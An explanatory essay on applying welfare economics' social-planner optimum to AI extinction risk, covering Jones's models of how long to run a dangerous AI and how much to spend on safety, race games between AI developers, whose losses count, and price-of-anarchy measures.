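# Using a social planner's optimum in AI risk policy when there is no global planner

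## What a social planner's optimum is, and who would have to carry it out

In welfare economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who controls every actor and maximises a stated measure of total welfare. The planner's optimum is the choice they would make, limited only by technology and resources. Economists have lately applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), which could raise living standards enormously but could also cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. For example, Jones (2023) worked out in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long a planner would keep using a productive but dangerous AI before shutting it down. No such planner exists. Rival companies and states each decide how fast to develop AI, so anyone using a result like Jones's has to ask how useful it is to those who control only part of the outcome.

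### The planner as a measuring device

*Social Planner's Problem* (Chen, 2022) describes the planner to students at Ohio State University as a "benevolent dictator". Treating the planner as a dictator lets an economist skip prices, bargaining and elections and go straight to who works, who consumes and what gets built. For the planner to be benevolent, someone has to supply a formula for how much each person's welfare counts. Different weights give different optima, so "the social optimum" always means the optimum under one particular formula.

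A social planner's optimum is useful as a benchmark for market outcomes. According to a standard theorem, a market outcome leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off, provided that markets exist for everything, everyone is fully informed, no firm can influence prices, and nobody's decisions spill over onto bystanders. If a market outcome falls short of this standard, at least one of the conditions doesn't hold, and economists can look for which.

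For AI, externalities matter most. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the person deciding does not count. Helbling (2010) points out in *What Are Externalities?* that these effects are sometimes tiny, but that large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in an economy. If a company rushes out a dangerous AI system and things go wrong, it bears some of the damage, but most of it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

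### A race between two developers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified race in which two developers, A and B, each work either always safely or always unsafely. An unsafe developer wins the prize against a safe rival, but at some risk of losing everything. When that risk is 25 percent, the payoffs are as follows, with A's listed first.

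| | B goes slowly and safely | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly and safely | 59, 59 (planner's choice, total 118) | 5.4, 91.2 (total 96.6) |
| A speeds up | 91.2, 5.4 (total 96.6) | 51, 51 (race equilibrium, total 102) |

If B goes slowly, A gets 59 by going slowly too and 91.2 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 5.4 by going slowly and 51 by speeding up. A does better by speeding up in both cases. B faces the same figures, so both speed up and get 51 each, when they would have got 59 each by going slowly. This is a race equilibrium, a set of choices by rival developers from which none gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and they call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Jones called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school. He said that a lab tells itself that whatever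 is going to happen will happen even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than the others, so it had better stay in the race.

In the table, when A breaks away from mutual restraint, A gains 32.2 and B loses 53.6. B's loss is an externality because A considers only its own gain. A planner would count both the gain and the loss, and so would keep both developers slow, for a total of 118. This outcome is called the first best, or the planner's optimum.

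In a second-best situation, at least one condition of the first best can't be met, and meeting the others may no longer be right. Suppose a regulator can bind A but not B, and B speeds up regardless. Slowing A then lowers the total from 102 to 96.6, even though the planner would slow both.

That result depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the game above, a disaster ruins only the developer who took the risk, but people usually worry about AI catastrophe because it would harm others too. If a disaster at either developer instead destroys both payoffs, and the two risks are independent, each developer expects 38.25 when both speed up. When only one speeds up, the fast developer expects 91.2 and the slow one 4.05. Speeding up is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is the same. But restraint by A alone now *raises* the total from 76.5 to 95.25, while cutting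 A's own payoff from 38.25 to 4.05. In the earlier game the same restraint lowered the total, and A would not choose it voluntarily in either version.

The planner in this table uses a narrow measure of welfare that counts only the two developers' payoffs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs and computes the pace that would maximise their joint payoff under a common rule, meaning one limit on development that binds every lab. He does not call the result a social optimum, because it leaves out what customers gain from AI and what a catastrophe would cost everyone outside the labs. For the same reason, a cartel that controlled every AI company but maximised only their joint payoff would not be a social planner.

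Not every race has to end badly. In the two-developer game, the only equilibrium is for both developers to go fast when the risk is below about 51 percent. Between 51 and 92 percent, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Above 92 percent, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a richer model where two firms adjust their speed continuously and watch each other's progress. When the hazard (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) is low, the firms race; when it is high enough, pure self-interest slows them down. This is somewhat reassuring, but self-interest offers the least protection against risks that are serious but not overwhelming. A large lead can also help. In Currie's (2026)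 draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a leader far enough ahead can choose the planner's optimum without fear that a rival will overtake it.

### Who decides in fact

Companies make most of the decisions that set the pace, such as how much computing power goes to research, when to train a stronger model and when to release it. Governments could constrain them by law, but the US administration has so far preferred agreements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that leading AI companies had accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each signatory is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board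 committee. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the signing to praise the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of later "laws or regulations", but Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Even a strict American statute would leave the regulation of developers elsewhere to their own governments.

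A loose coalition is another candidate. Fudenberg and Koh recount how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort on the tools a slowdown would require. Such support can change what companies expect of one another, which matters a good deal when both speed and restraint are possible equilibria, but it gives nobody the power to make a rival slow down.

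The list of independent actors in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also includes universities and open-source communities, whose members publish software for anyone to use. The paper concludes that none of these actors can coordinate AI development alone. The list extends beyond the few laboratories that work at the frontier, but the dilemma in the table arises with just two developers.

### What the planner is assumed to be able to do

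The economist James Buchanan took from Knut Wicksell, an earlier Swedish economist, the advice that economists should "cease acting as if government were a benevolent despot" (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2003). This advice applies to AI policy because a planner's optimum for AI assumes that the planner has three powers, which usually go unmentioned.

One of the planner's powers is to stop every developer. If AI carries a 2 percent annual risk of extinction, the planner in Jones's simple model immediately shuts down everyone's AI. Jones sets aside "the important issue of how that could be achieved". Covering every developer matters because, in Gan's main calibration, a single lab that slows to the jointly best pace achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three labs.

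The planner can also stop later if the danger turns out to be growing, which makes it much safer to begin. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and doubles after ten years. A planner who halts then has run a total risk of about 10 percent. If nobody can halt, and development continues for another thirty years at the higher hazard, the same decision to start leads to a total risk of about 50 percent. Whether a late stop will be possible is an open question. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article about Jones's work, refers to a rush toward a future in which "AI can't be turned off". A halt may not end the danger either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that have already gotten ahead of safety research continue to generate risk during a pause, until the research catches up.

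Finally, the planner can share the gains. In Jones's model, everyone gets the same consumption, so it makes no difference to anybody who builds the technology first. In a race, the winner can end up with more than the loser, and Currie represents this gap as the fraction of the winner's consumption that the loser goes without. If the fraction is zero, the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader can choose the planner's optimum. At 30 percent, the leader can do this only with a substantial head start; otherwise it has to use more AI than the planner would to deter the rival. Failing to share the gains therefore raises the risk for everyone, as well as making the outcome unfair.

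### How people use the optimum

Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. Once a number exists, though, people will want to do something with it.

The most modest use of a planner's optimum is as a benchmark. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build AI of human-level generality, compares the point at which rivals deploy their systems with the point at which a planner would, to show that the race is inefficient. The objection is that the size of the gap depends on the assumed hazard and on whose losses count, and even a wide gap is no evidence that any available policy could close it.

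A more ambitious use is to treat the optimum as a target. A government might set a tax so that companies slow to the planner's pace, or states might write that pace into a treaty. Jones mentioned both kinds of policy to Gilson: a tax on GPUs (the chips used to train AI) that could pay for safety research, and international agreements modelled on those for nuclear weapons. But the planner's figure assumes that everyone obeys, so a tax or treaty that reaches only some developers may need a quite different figure.

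The optimum can also serve as an ideal, where any step toward it counts as progress even if nobody expects to reach it. The objection is that a step that would be right if everyone took it can make things worse when one party takes it alone, as A's restraint does in the first version of the two-developer game.

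## Computing the optimum and choosing whose losses to count

Computing how much AI risk a planner should accept requires estimates of how much growth AI brings, how dangerous it is, and how much people value staying alive compared with consuming more. Jones bases the last of these on the values of life that US policymakers already use. He tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up".

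### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simple model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as the planner lets it run. A person who starts with a consumption of 1 has e^(gT) after T years. Humanity survives those years with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard. To keep the mathematics short, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Death counts as zero, so expected welfare is proportional to

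e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the welfare that a person gets from a year at consumption c.

Running the AI for one more year adds about g × c × u′(c) to each survivor's annual welfare, where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner stops when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

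The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises, which is why the planner eventually wants to stop.

Suppose that AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year. The planner runs it until v reaches 10. Under log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold, compared with the roughly 18-fold growth in US output per person since 1870. At 10 percent a year, this takes 40 years. The probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67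 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

At a hazard of 2 percent, the planner shuts the AI down at once because g/δ is only 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that. Immediate shutdown becomes optimal at a hazard of about 1.67 percent. At 1.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for less than seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10 percent. Nobody can currently estimate the hazard from AI precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

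The optimum also doesn't show how little the last years of running the AI add to expected welfare. In the 1 percent case, expected welfare is 6.00 without AI and 6.70 if the planner runs it for the optimal 40 years. Stopping after 20 years gives up about a fifth of that gain, leaving expected welfare at 6.55, but cuts the total risk of extinction from 33 percent to 18 percent.

Jones assumes that there is no growth without AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, instead assumes the economy grows by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. In the case where this changes the result most, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

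### Risk aversion and longer lives

Log utility is a strong assumption because it puts no ceiling on how good life can get. The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and log utility corresponds to γ = 1. When γ is 2, Jones's formula for annual welfare becomes 7 − 1/c. Today's average American, with c = 1, gets 6, and infinite consumption would bring only 7. Someone who already has six-sevenths of the maximum welfare should not gamble much for the rest. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2 percent.

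In a second model, Jones replaces the gradual hazard with a single decision. The planner either adopts AI and takes a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
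|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A planner with γ of 2 or 3 gains little from even infinite wealth but a great deal from longer lives, because extra years of life don't run into diminishing returns as extra consumption does. In this calibration, the planner's discount rate for future welfare, which combines impatience and mortality, is 2 percent a year without AI and 1.5 percent if AI halves mortality. A steady stream of welfare is worth a third more at the lower rate, which is enough by itself to justify a risk of 25 percent.

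Anyone who quotes Jones as saying that an economist would accept only a 2 percent risk, or as much as a third, is therefore choosing one cell of a table. The cells with low acceptable risks are based on the assumption that AI makes people richer but no healthier. I would not call that the natural default, since Jones himself thinks that an AI capable of producing 10 percent growth would surely reduce mortality too. But halving the death rate is also a guess, and it changes the answer more than anything else in the lower two rows.

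### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The first paper, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. Jones starts from the value US agencies place on a life, around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

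The optimal safety budget depends as much on what spending can achieve as on what survival is worth. The baseline assumes a 1 percent extinction risk that arrives in ten years and places no value on future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. More effective safety work doesn't always call for a bigger budget. The best share falls to 12.5 percent if a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, because less money is needed, and to 7.2 percent if it would remove only 20 percent, because the money achieves so little.

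Jones had to guess most of these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk of 0 to 2 percent, a removable share of 0 to 100 percent, and a value of life of $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent, where the risk was tiny or money hardly reduced it. In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending buys about three dollars' worth of survival. If spending were a fifth as effective, that dollar would buy about 60 cents' worth, so the best budget would be zero.

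The 33.1 percent depends on Jones's choice of ranges, so one should not read it as the probability that AI safety spending is a waste. When he lets the extinction risk reach 10 percent, the share of zeros drops to 12.8 percent and the average budget rises to 20.7 percent of GDP. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, and he lists the evidence on it as an open question.

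### Present people or future people

Jones's baseline spending figure, 15.8 percent of GDP, counts only people alive now. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5 percent. This fits the common view that concern for future generations calls for more caution.

When the decision is whether to adopt AI at all, giving the future more weight can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. For the planner with γ = 2 who expects infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because all the later generations would live longer as well. The 91.2 percent figure depends heavily on the birth rate staying the same while people live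 longer, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a stable population, Jones finds that a planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double life expectancy.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. But when Bostrom allows safety research to lower the risk over time, he finds that waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years.

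The 97 percent figure depends heavily on leaving out the unborn. People alive today will die anyway, so extinction would take a few decades from each of them, but it would deprive later generations of their entire lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should.

The choice of whom to count, including whether to count future people, can also be implicit in a discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the rate for the welfare of a whole population as the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. With deaths and births both at 1 percent a year and an extinction risk of 0.5 percent, the rate is 0.5 percent. A person who cares only about their own life does not subtract births, so their rate is 1.5 percent. A constant annual benefit is worth three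 times as much at the first rate as at the second.

Jones raises a related doubt about his own planner, who treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

A few economists also ask whether AI systems should count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a parameter to set the value of the resources that AI agents consume for purposes no human has verified. Setting it to zero treats those resources as lost, while setting it to one treats them as the legitimate consumption of humanity's successors, so an apparent economic catastrophe becomes a transition between generations.

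### Developers or everyone

Gan's joint optimum for the labs leaves out the public, and the two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a sense of how much that can matter. The planner there deploys human-level AI only if its value exceeds

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of deployment, π the probability that it goes safely and D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The 2 is there because both players suffer it. Let I be 1, D be 10 and π be 90 percent. A developer that counted only its own loss would need a value of 2.2, and the planner needs 3.3. If 98 bystanders would suffer the same loss as the two players, a planner who counted all of them would need 112. The bystanders' gains from AI would have to go into the calculation too, on the other side. Wages are a further effect on outsiders: the planner in *AI Misalignment and the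 Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) counts changes in pay and in common risk that private investors take as given.

In Jones's original model, everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger, so no such gap arises and population size cancels out. A planner who counts a thousand people runs the AI for the same 40 years as one who counts eight billion.

### One country or the world

The cancellation fails when one group gets the gains and everyone bears the risk. Suppose AI brings its 10 percent growth to only half the world's people, while its 1 percent hazard threatens them all. If the half that gains counts only itself, it still wants to run the AI for 40 years. A planner who counts everyone equally compares an average gain of 5 percent a year with an expected loss of 6 percent, and so never runs the AI.

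Counting only one country's losses can distort safety spending in the same way. If the economy in Jones's 2025 model is treated as the whole world's and divided into five equal countries, a country that funds safety by itself and counts only its own citizens gets a fifth of the benefit. Its first dollar buys its citizens about 60 cents' worth of survival, so it spends nothing. If all five countries reason like this, none of them spends anything, although a planner for the five would spend 15.8 percent of GDP.

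The US government has argued for years about whose losses to count in its climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. A ton emitted in Ohio does most of its damage abroad, so the figure depends heavily on whether losses in other countries count. The official figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), except for the $230, which is from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

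| Who made the estimate | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, for 2030 emissions | The world's | 2.5% | 50 (2007 dollars) |
| First Trump administration, in a 2019 rule | The United States' | 7% / 3% | 1 / 8 (2016 dollars) |
| Biden administration, interim, for 2030 emissions | The world's | 2.5% | 89 (2020 dollars) |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023, for 2030 emissions | The world's | 2.5% / 2% / 1.5% | 140 / 230 / 380 (2020 dollars) |

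The fall from $50 to between $1 and $8 reflects both the exclusion of foreigners and the first Trump administration's use of a higher discount rate. The difference between 3 and 7 percent alone accounts for a factor of eight. A better comparison holds the rate steady. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), most of them EPA economists writing in a personal capacity, estimate the damage to the United States alone from 2030 emissions. At a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, they get $10 to $65 a ton from effects on GDP, or $46 to $99 once they add deaths from heat and wildfire smoke. The second range is very roughly a fifth to two-fifths of EPA's $230, though the two studies model the damage differently and both leave much of it out.

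Supporters of a domestic figure can appeal to ordinary practice, since the White House's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. Supporters of a global figure reply that damage abroad also harms Americans through trade, investment and security, and that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) adds that the models then available for estimating the US share missed much of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics doubt other countries will fully reciprocate.

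Reciprocity is the argument that carries over best to AI. It gives even a purely self-interested government a reason to use a global figure, if doing so changes what others do. Otherwise, the government has to justify the global figure on moral grounds.

The second Trump administration has largely stopped using either figure. An executive order of January 2025 withdrew the earlier estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, and should consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. He argued that the uncertainties were too great. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's analysis left out the cost of the emissions, according to Resources for the Future's *Losing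 the Endangerment Finding*. In late October, as Zycher (2026) notes in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, the industry EPA had prepared its 2023 estimates to regulate.

Uncertainty about the damage is a good reason to publish a range. Leaving the damage out of the sum means counting it as zero, which is an estimate lower than every figure in the table. Anyone who adds up the economic benefits of AI but declines to put a number on its risk because the hazard is unknown is also counting that risk as zero.

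### Rich and poor countries

Even a planner who counts the whole world has to decide how much weight to give each person's welfare. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and so would accept more risk. In his log model, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 years of their own consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. They would want to run the AI for 63 years, at a total risk of 47 percent.

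A planner who weights everyone's welfare equally would want to transfer money from rich countries to poor ones before even considering AI or the climate. Under log utility, a dollar brings ten times as much welfare to someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American. Some climate economists avoid these transfers by using Negishi weights, named after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. Each person's weight is the inverse of the welfare they would gain from an extra dollar. The average American's welfare then gets ten times the weight of the poorer person's, so a dollar counts the same whoever has it and the planner sees no gain in transfers.

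The table applies both sets of weights to a world with equal numbers of these two kinds of people, growth of 10 percent, a hazard of 1 percent and log utility. The weights stay at their starting values.

| | Everyone gets the growth | Only the rich get the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52 years, total risk 40% | 3 years, total risk 3% |
| Negishi weights | 42 years, total risk 34% | 36 years, total risk 30% |

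If everyone gets the growth, a planner using equal weights accepts more risk than one using Negishi weights, because the poor want the growth badly. If only the rich get it, the planner using equal weights rejects AI almost entirely, while the choice under Negishi weights barely changes. The defence of Negishi weights is that they separate how to handle a shared danger from how to redistribute the world's income. But they do so by taking the present distribution as given, and a planner who uses them will impose a large risk on poor people who get nothing in return. That seems to me a serious defect when the technology's owners may keep most of the gains.

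### What to state beside an "optimal risk" figure

Anyone who publishes such a figure should name the people whose welfare it counts, their weights, and how they share the gains. They should also give the assumed growth and hazard, the value of a year of life, the degree of risk aversion, the discount rate if it affects the result, and any change in mortality. Readers need to know what happens if the planner rejects AI, since a world with 2 percent growth is a better alternative than a stagnant one. They also need to know whether the risk is annual, one-time or a total over many years, because 1 percent a year and 33 percent over 40 years describe the same policy in Jones's model. Because the planner controls every developer, the figure is not permission for any one of them to run that risk.

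A usable version of Jones's best-known result would read: "Suppose that a planner controls all AI, everyone shares equally in 10 percent annual growth, there is no growth without AI, and AI does not change mortality. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and utility is logarithmic, the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33 percent when the hazard is 1 percent a year, but accepts no risk when the hazard is 2 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the 33 percent falls to 4 percent. In the logarithmic case with a 1 percent hazard, stopping after 20 years would cut the risk to 18 percent and keep almost four-fifths of the gain."

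## Measuring how much is lost without cooperation

A planner's optimum shows what rivals could achieve together. Comparing it with the outcome they reach when each decides alone shows how much welfare their rivalry loses. Computer scientists who study networks usually measure this loss with the price of anarchy, which is welfare at the planner's optimum divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that rivalry loses nothing, and a ratio of 2 means that it halves welfare. The measure works well for road traffic and for some models of an AI race, but in other models the ratio is meaningless.

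### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, studied how much performance the internet loses because nobody directs its traffic. Because users want short delays, the price of anarchy here is the delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible delay. In their simplest example, two senders each have one unit of data and can choose between two identical links, and delay is measured by the load on the busier link. A planner would give each sender its own link, so the busier link would carry 1. If both senders instead pick a link at random with equal odds, neither can do better by changing its own odds, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries 2, so the busier link carries 1.5 on average and the price of anarchy is 1.5.

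These two senders also have a good equilibrium, in which each uses a different link. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou argued that reaching the best equilibrium already takes some implicit coordination, and they wanted to measure how much is lost without any. They first called their measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou later coined the name "price of anarchy", which they used in the journal version of their paper, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009).

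The best-known result comes from *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001). Suppose drivers can take either of two roads between two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes an hour if everyone uses it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on in proportion. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. A planner would send half the drivers along each road. Those on the wide road would still need an hour, but the others would need half an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

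Each driver on the narrow road slows down all the others and ignores that delay when choosing a route. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is still at most 4/3 in any network, however large, as long as the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, called the finding "a welcome surprise". The proof builds up the planner's traffic in two steps. Routing half of the drivers takes at least a quarter of the total travel time at equilibrium, and adding the other half adds at least another half of that total, however the planner routes them. The planner therefore can't get total travel time below three-quarters of its equilibrium level.

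The bound disappears if delays can rise more steeply. If the time on the narrow road, in hours, is the tenth power of the share of drivers who use it, everyone still takes it and needs an hour. A planner who diverts 21 percent of the drivers to the wide road cuts the time on the narrow one to about five and a half minutes and the average to 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. The danger from AI could plausibly rise just as steeply with the speed of development, so the traffic result is no reason to expect rivalry between AI developers to do little harm.

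### Several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the worst one can be a poor guide to what will happen. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, instead compares the best equilibrium with the optimum and calls the ratio the price of stability. Suppose ten users can each connect to a network through a line that costs 1 or a line that costs 10, and everyone on a line splits its cost equally. If all ten are on the expensive line, each pays 1. Anyone who switched to the cheap line alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move. This worst equilibrium costs ten times the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 10. The best equilibrium, with everybody on the cheap line, is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

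Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the planner's optimum. Suppose three users can split the cost of a 1.01 line equally, or buy private lines for 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Sharing would cost each of them 0.337, so the third user buys a private line for 0.333. The other two would then owe 0.505 each, so the second buys a private line for 0.5, and the first then buys one for 1. Together they pay 1.83, when sharing would have cost 1.01. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.83/1.01, or about 1.8.

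Anshelevich and colleagues recommend using the price of stability when someone can propose a plan that each user is free to accept or reject, and the price of anarchy when no one mediates between them. For AI, the price of stability measures the loss that would remain if developers agreed on the best arrangement that none of them wanted to break. Any further loss in the worst equilibrium comes from developers' expectations of one another, and a credible proposal might be enough to remove it.

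The two-developer game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* illustrates both kinds of loss. At a 25 percent risk of ruin, racing yields a total payoff of 102, compared with the planner's 118. Racing is the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.16, and talking won't help. At a 60 percent risk, the planner's total is still 118, but racing yields only 54.4. Mutual restraint is now also an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 2.2 and the price of stability is 1.

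The price of anarchy in this game reaches almost 11 at a risk of 92 percent. At a slightly higher risk, racing stops being an equilibrium and the ratio drops to 1. A tiny change in the assumed risk can therefore eliminate the whole measured loss, so anyone who reports the price of anarchy near such a boundary should give its value on both sides.

### A race that is worse than no AI

Currie adds two rival teams to Jones's simple model, using the case with log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. The paper is a student's draft from February 2026 and still has a few "TODO" notes, so its figures are worth recomputing.

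Each team chooses how much AI to use, which can be read as a number of years, as in Jones's model. One team has a head start worth 1.8 years. The team with the larger sum of head start and AI use wins, and the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner. The winner's AI use determines the risk of extinction, which both teams share.

The outcome depends on whether the trailing team finds it worthwhile to overtake. To overtake, it has to use AI for 1.8 years longer than the leader, which adds a risk of about 1.8 percent. It then avoids the 30 percent cut in consumption, which is worth 0.357 under log utility. Overtaking is worthwhile until a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption, because 1.8 percent of 20 is about 0.357. The leader can deter its rival only by using AI until both teams are that rich, whereas a planner would stop at 10 years.

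| | AI use | Chance of survival | Winner's expected welfare | Loser's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Planner's optimum | 40 | 67% | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Race equilibrium | 140 | 25% | 4.93 | 4.85 |

The draft lists AI use in the race as 139, but the formula yields 139.9. The chances of survival printed as "0.25%" and "0.67%" should be 25 and 67 percent. The draft also doesn't specify whose expected utility is 4.9, but the formula shows that it is the winner's. The price of anarchy for the winner is 6.70/4.93, or 1.36. Counting both teams, with a planner who treats them alike, raises it only to 1.37 here, because the survivors are so rich that losing 30 percent of their consumption hardly matters to them.

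Welfare in this model is proportional to the chance of survival, so a price of anarchy of 1.36, almost the same as in the traffic example, represents a serious loss. Moving from the planner's optimum to the race is as bad as adding an independent 26 percent chance of extinction to the planner's outcome. The race is also worse for both teams than having no AI at all, and the difference is equivalent to an 18 percent chance of extinction. Neither team can bring back the world without AI by stopping on its own, because the other would then win.

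These results depend heavily on the size of the head start, which Currie varies because it has no clear real-world counterpart in this version of the model. The table below applies the draft's formulas to other values.

| Head start | AI use in the race | Chance of survival | Winner's expected welfare | Price of anarchy | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 6.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
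| 3 | 61 | 55% | 6.58 | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 140 | 25% | 4.93 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 298 | 5% | 1.81 | 3.7 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 655 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 66 | 6.60 |

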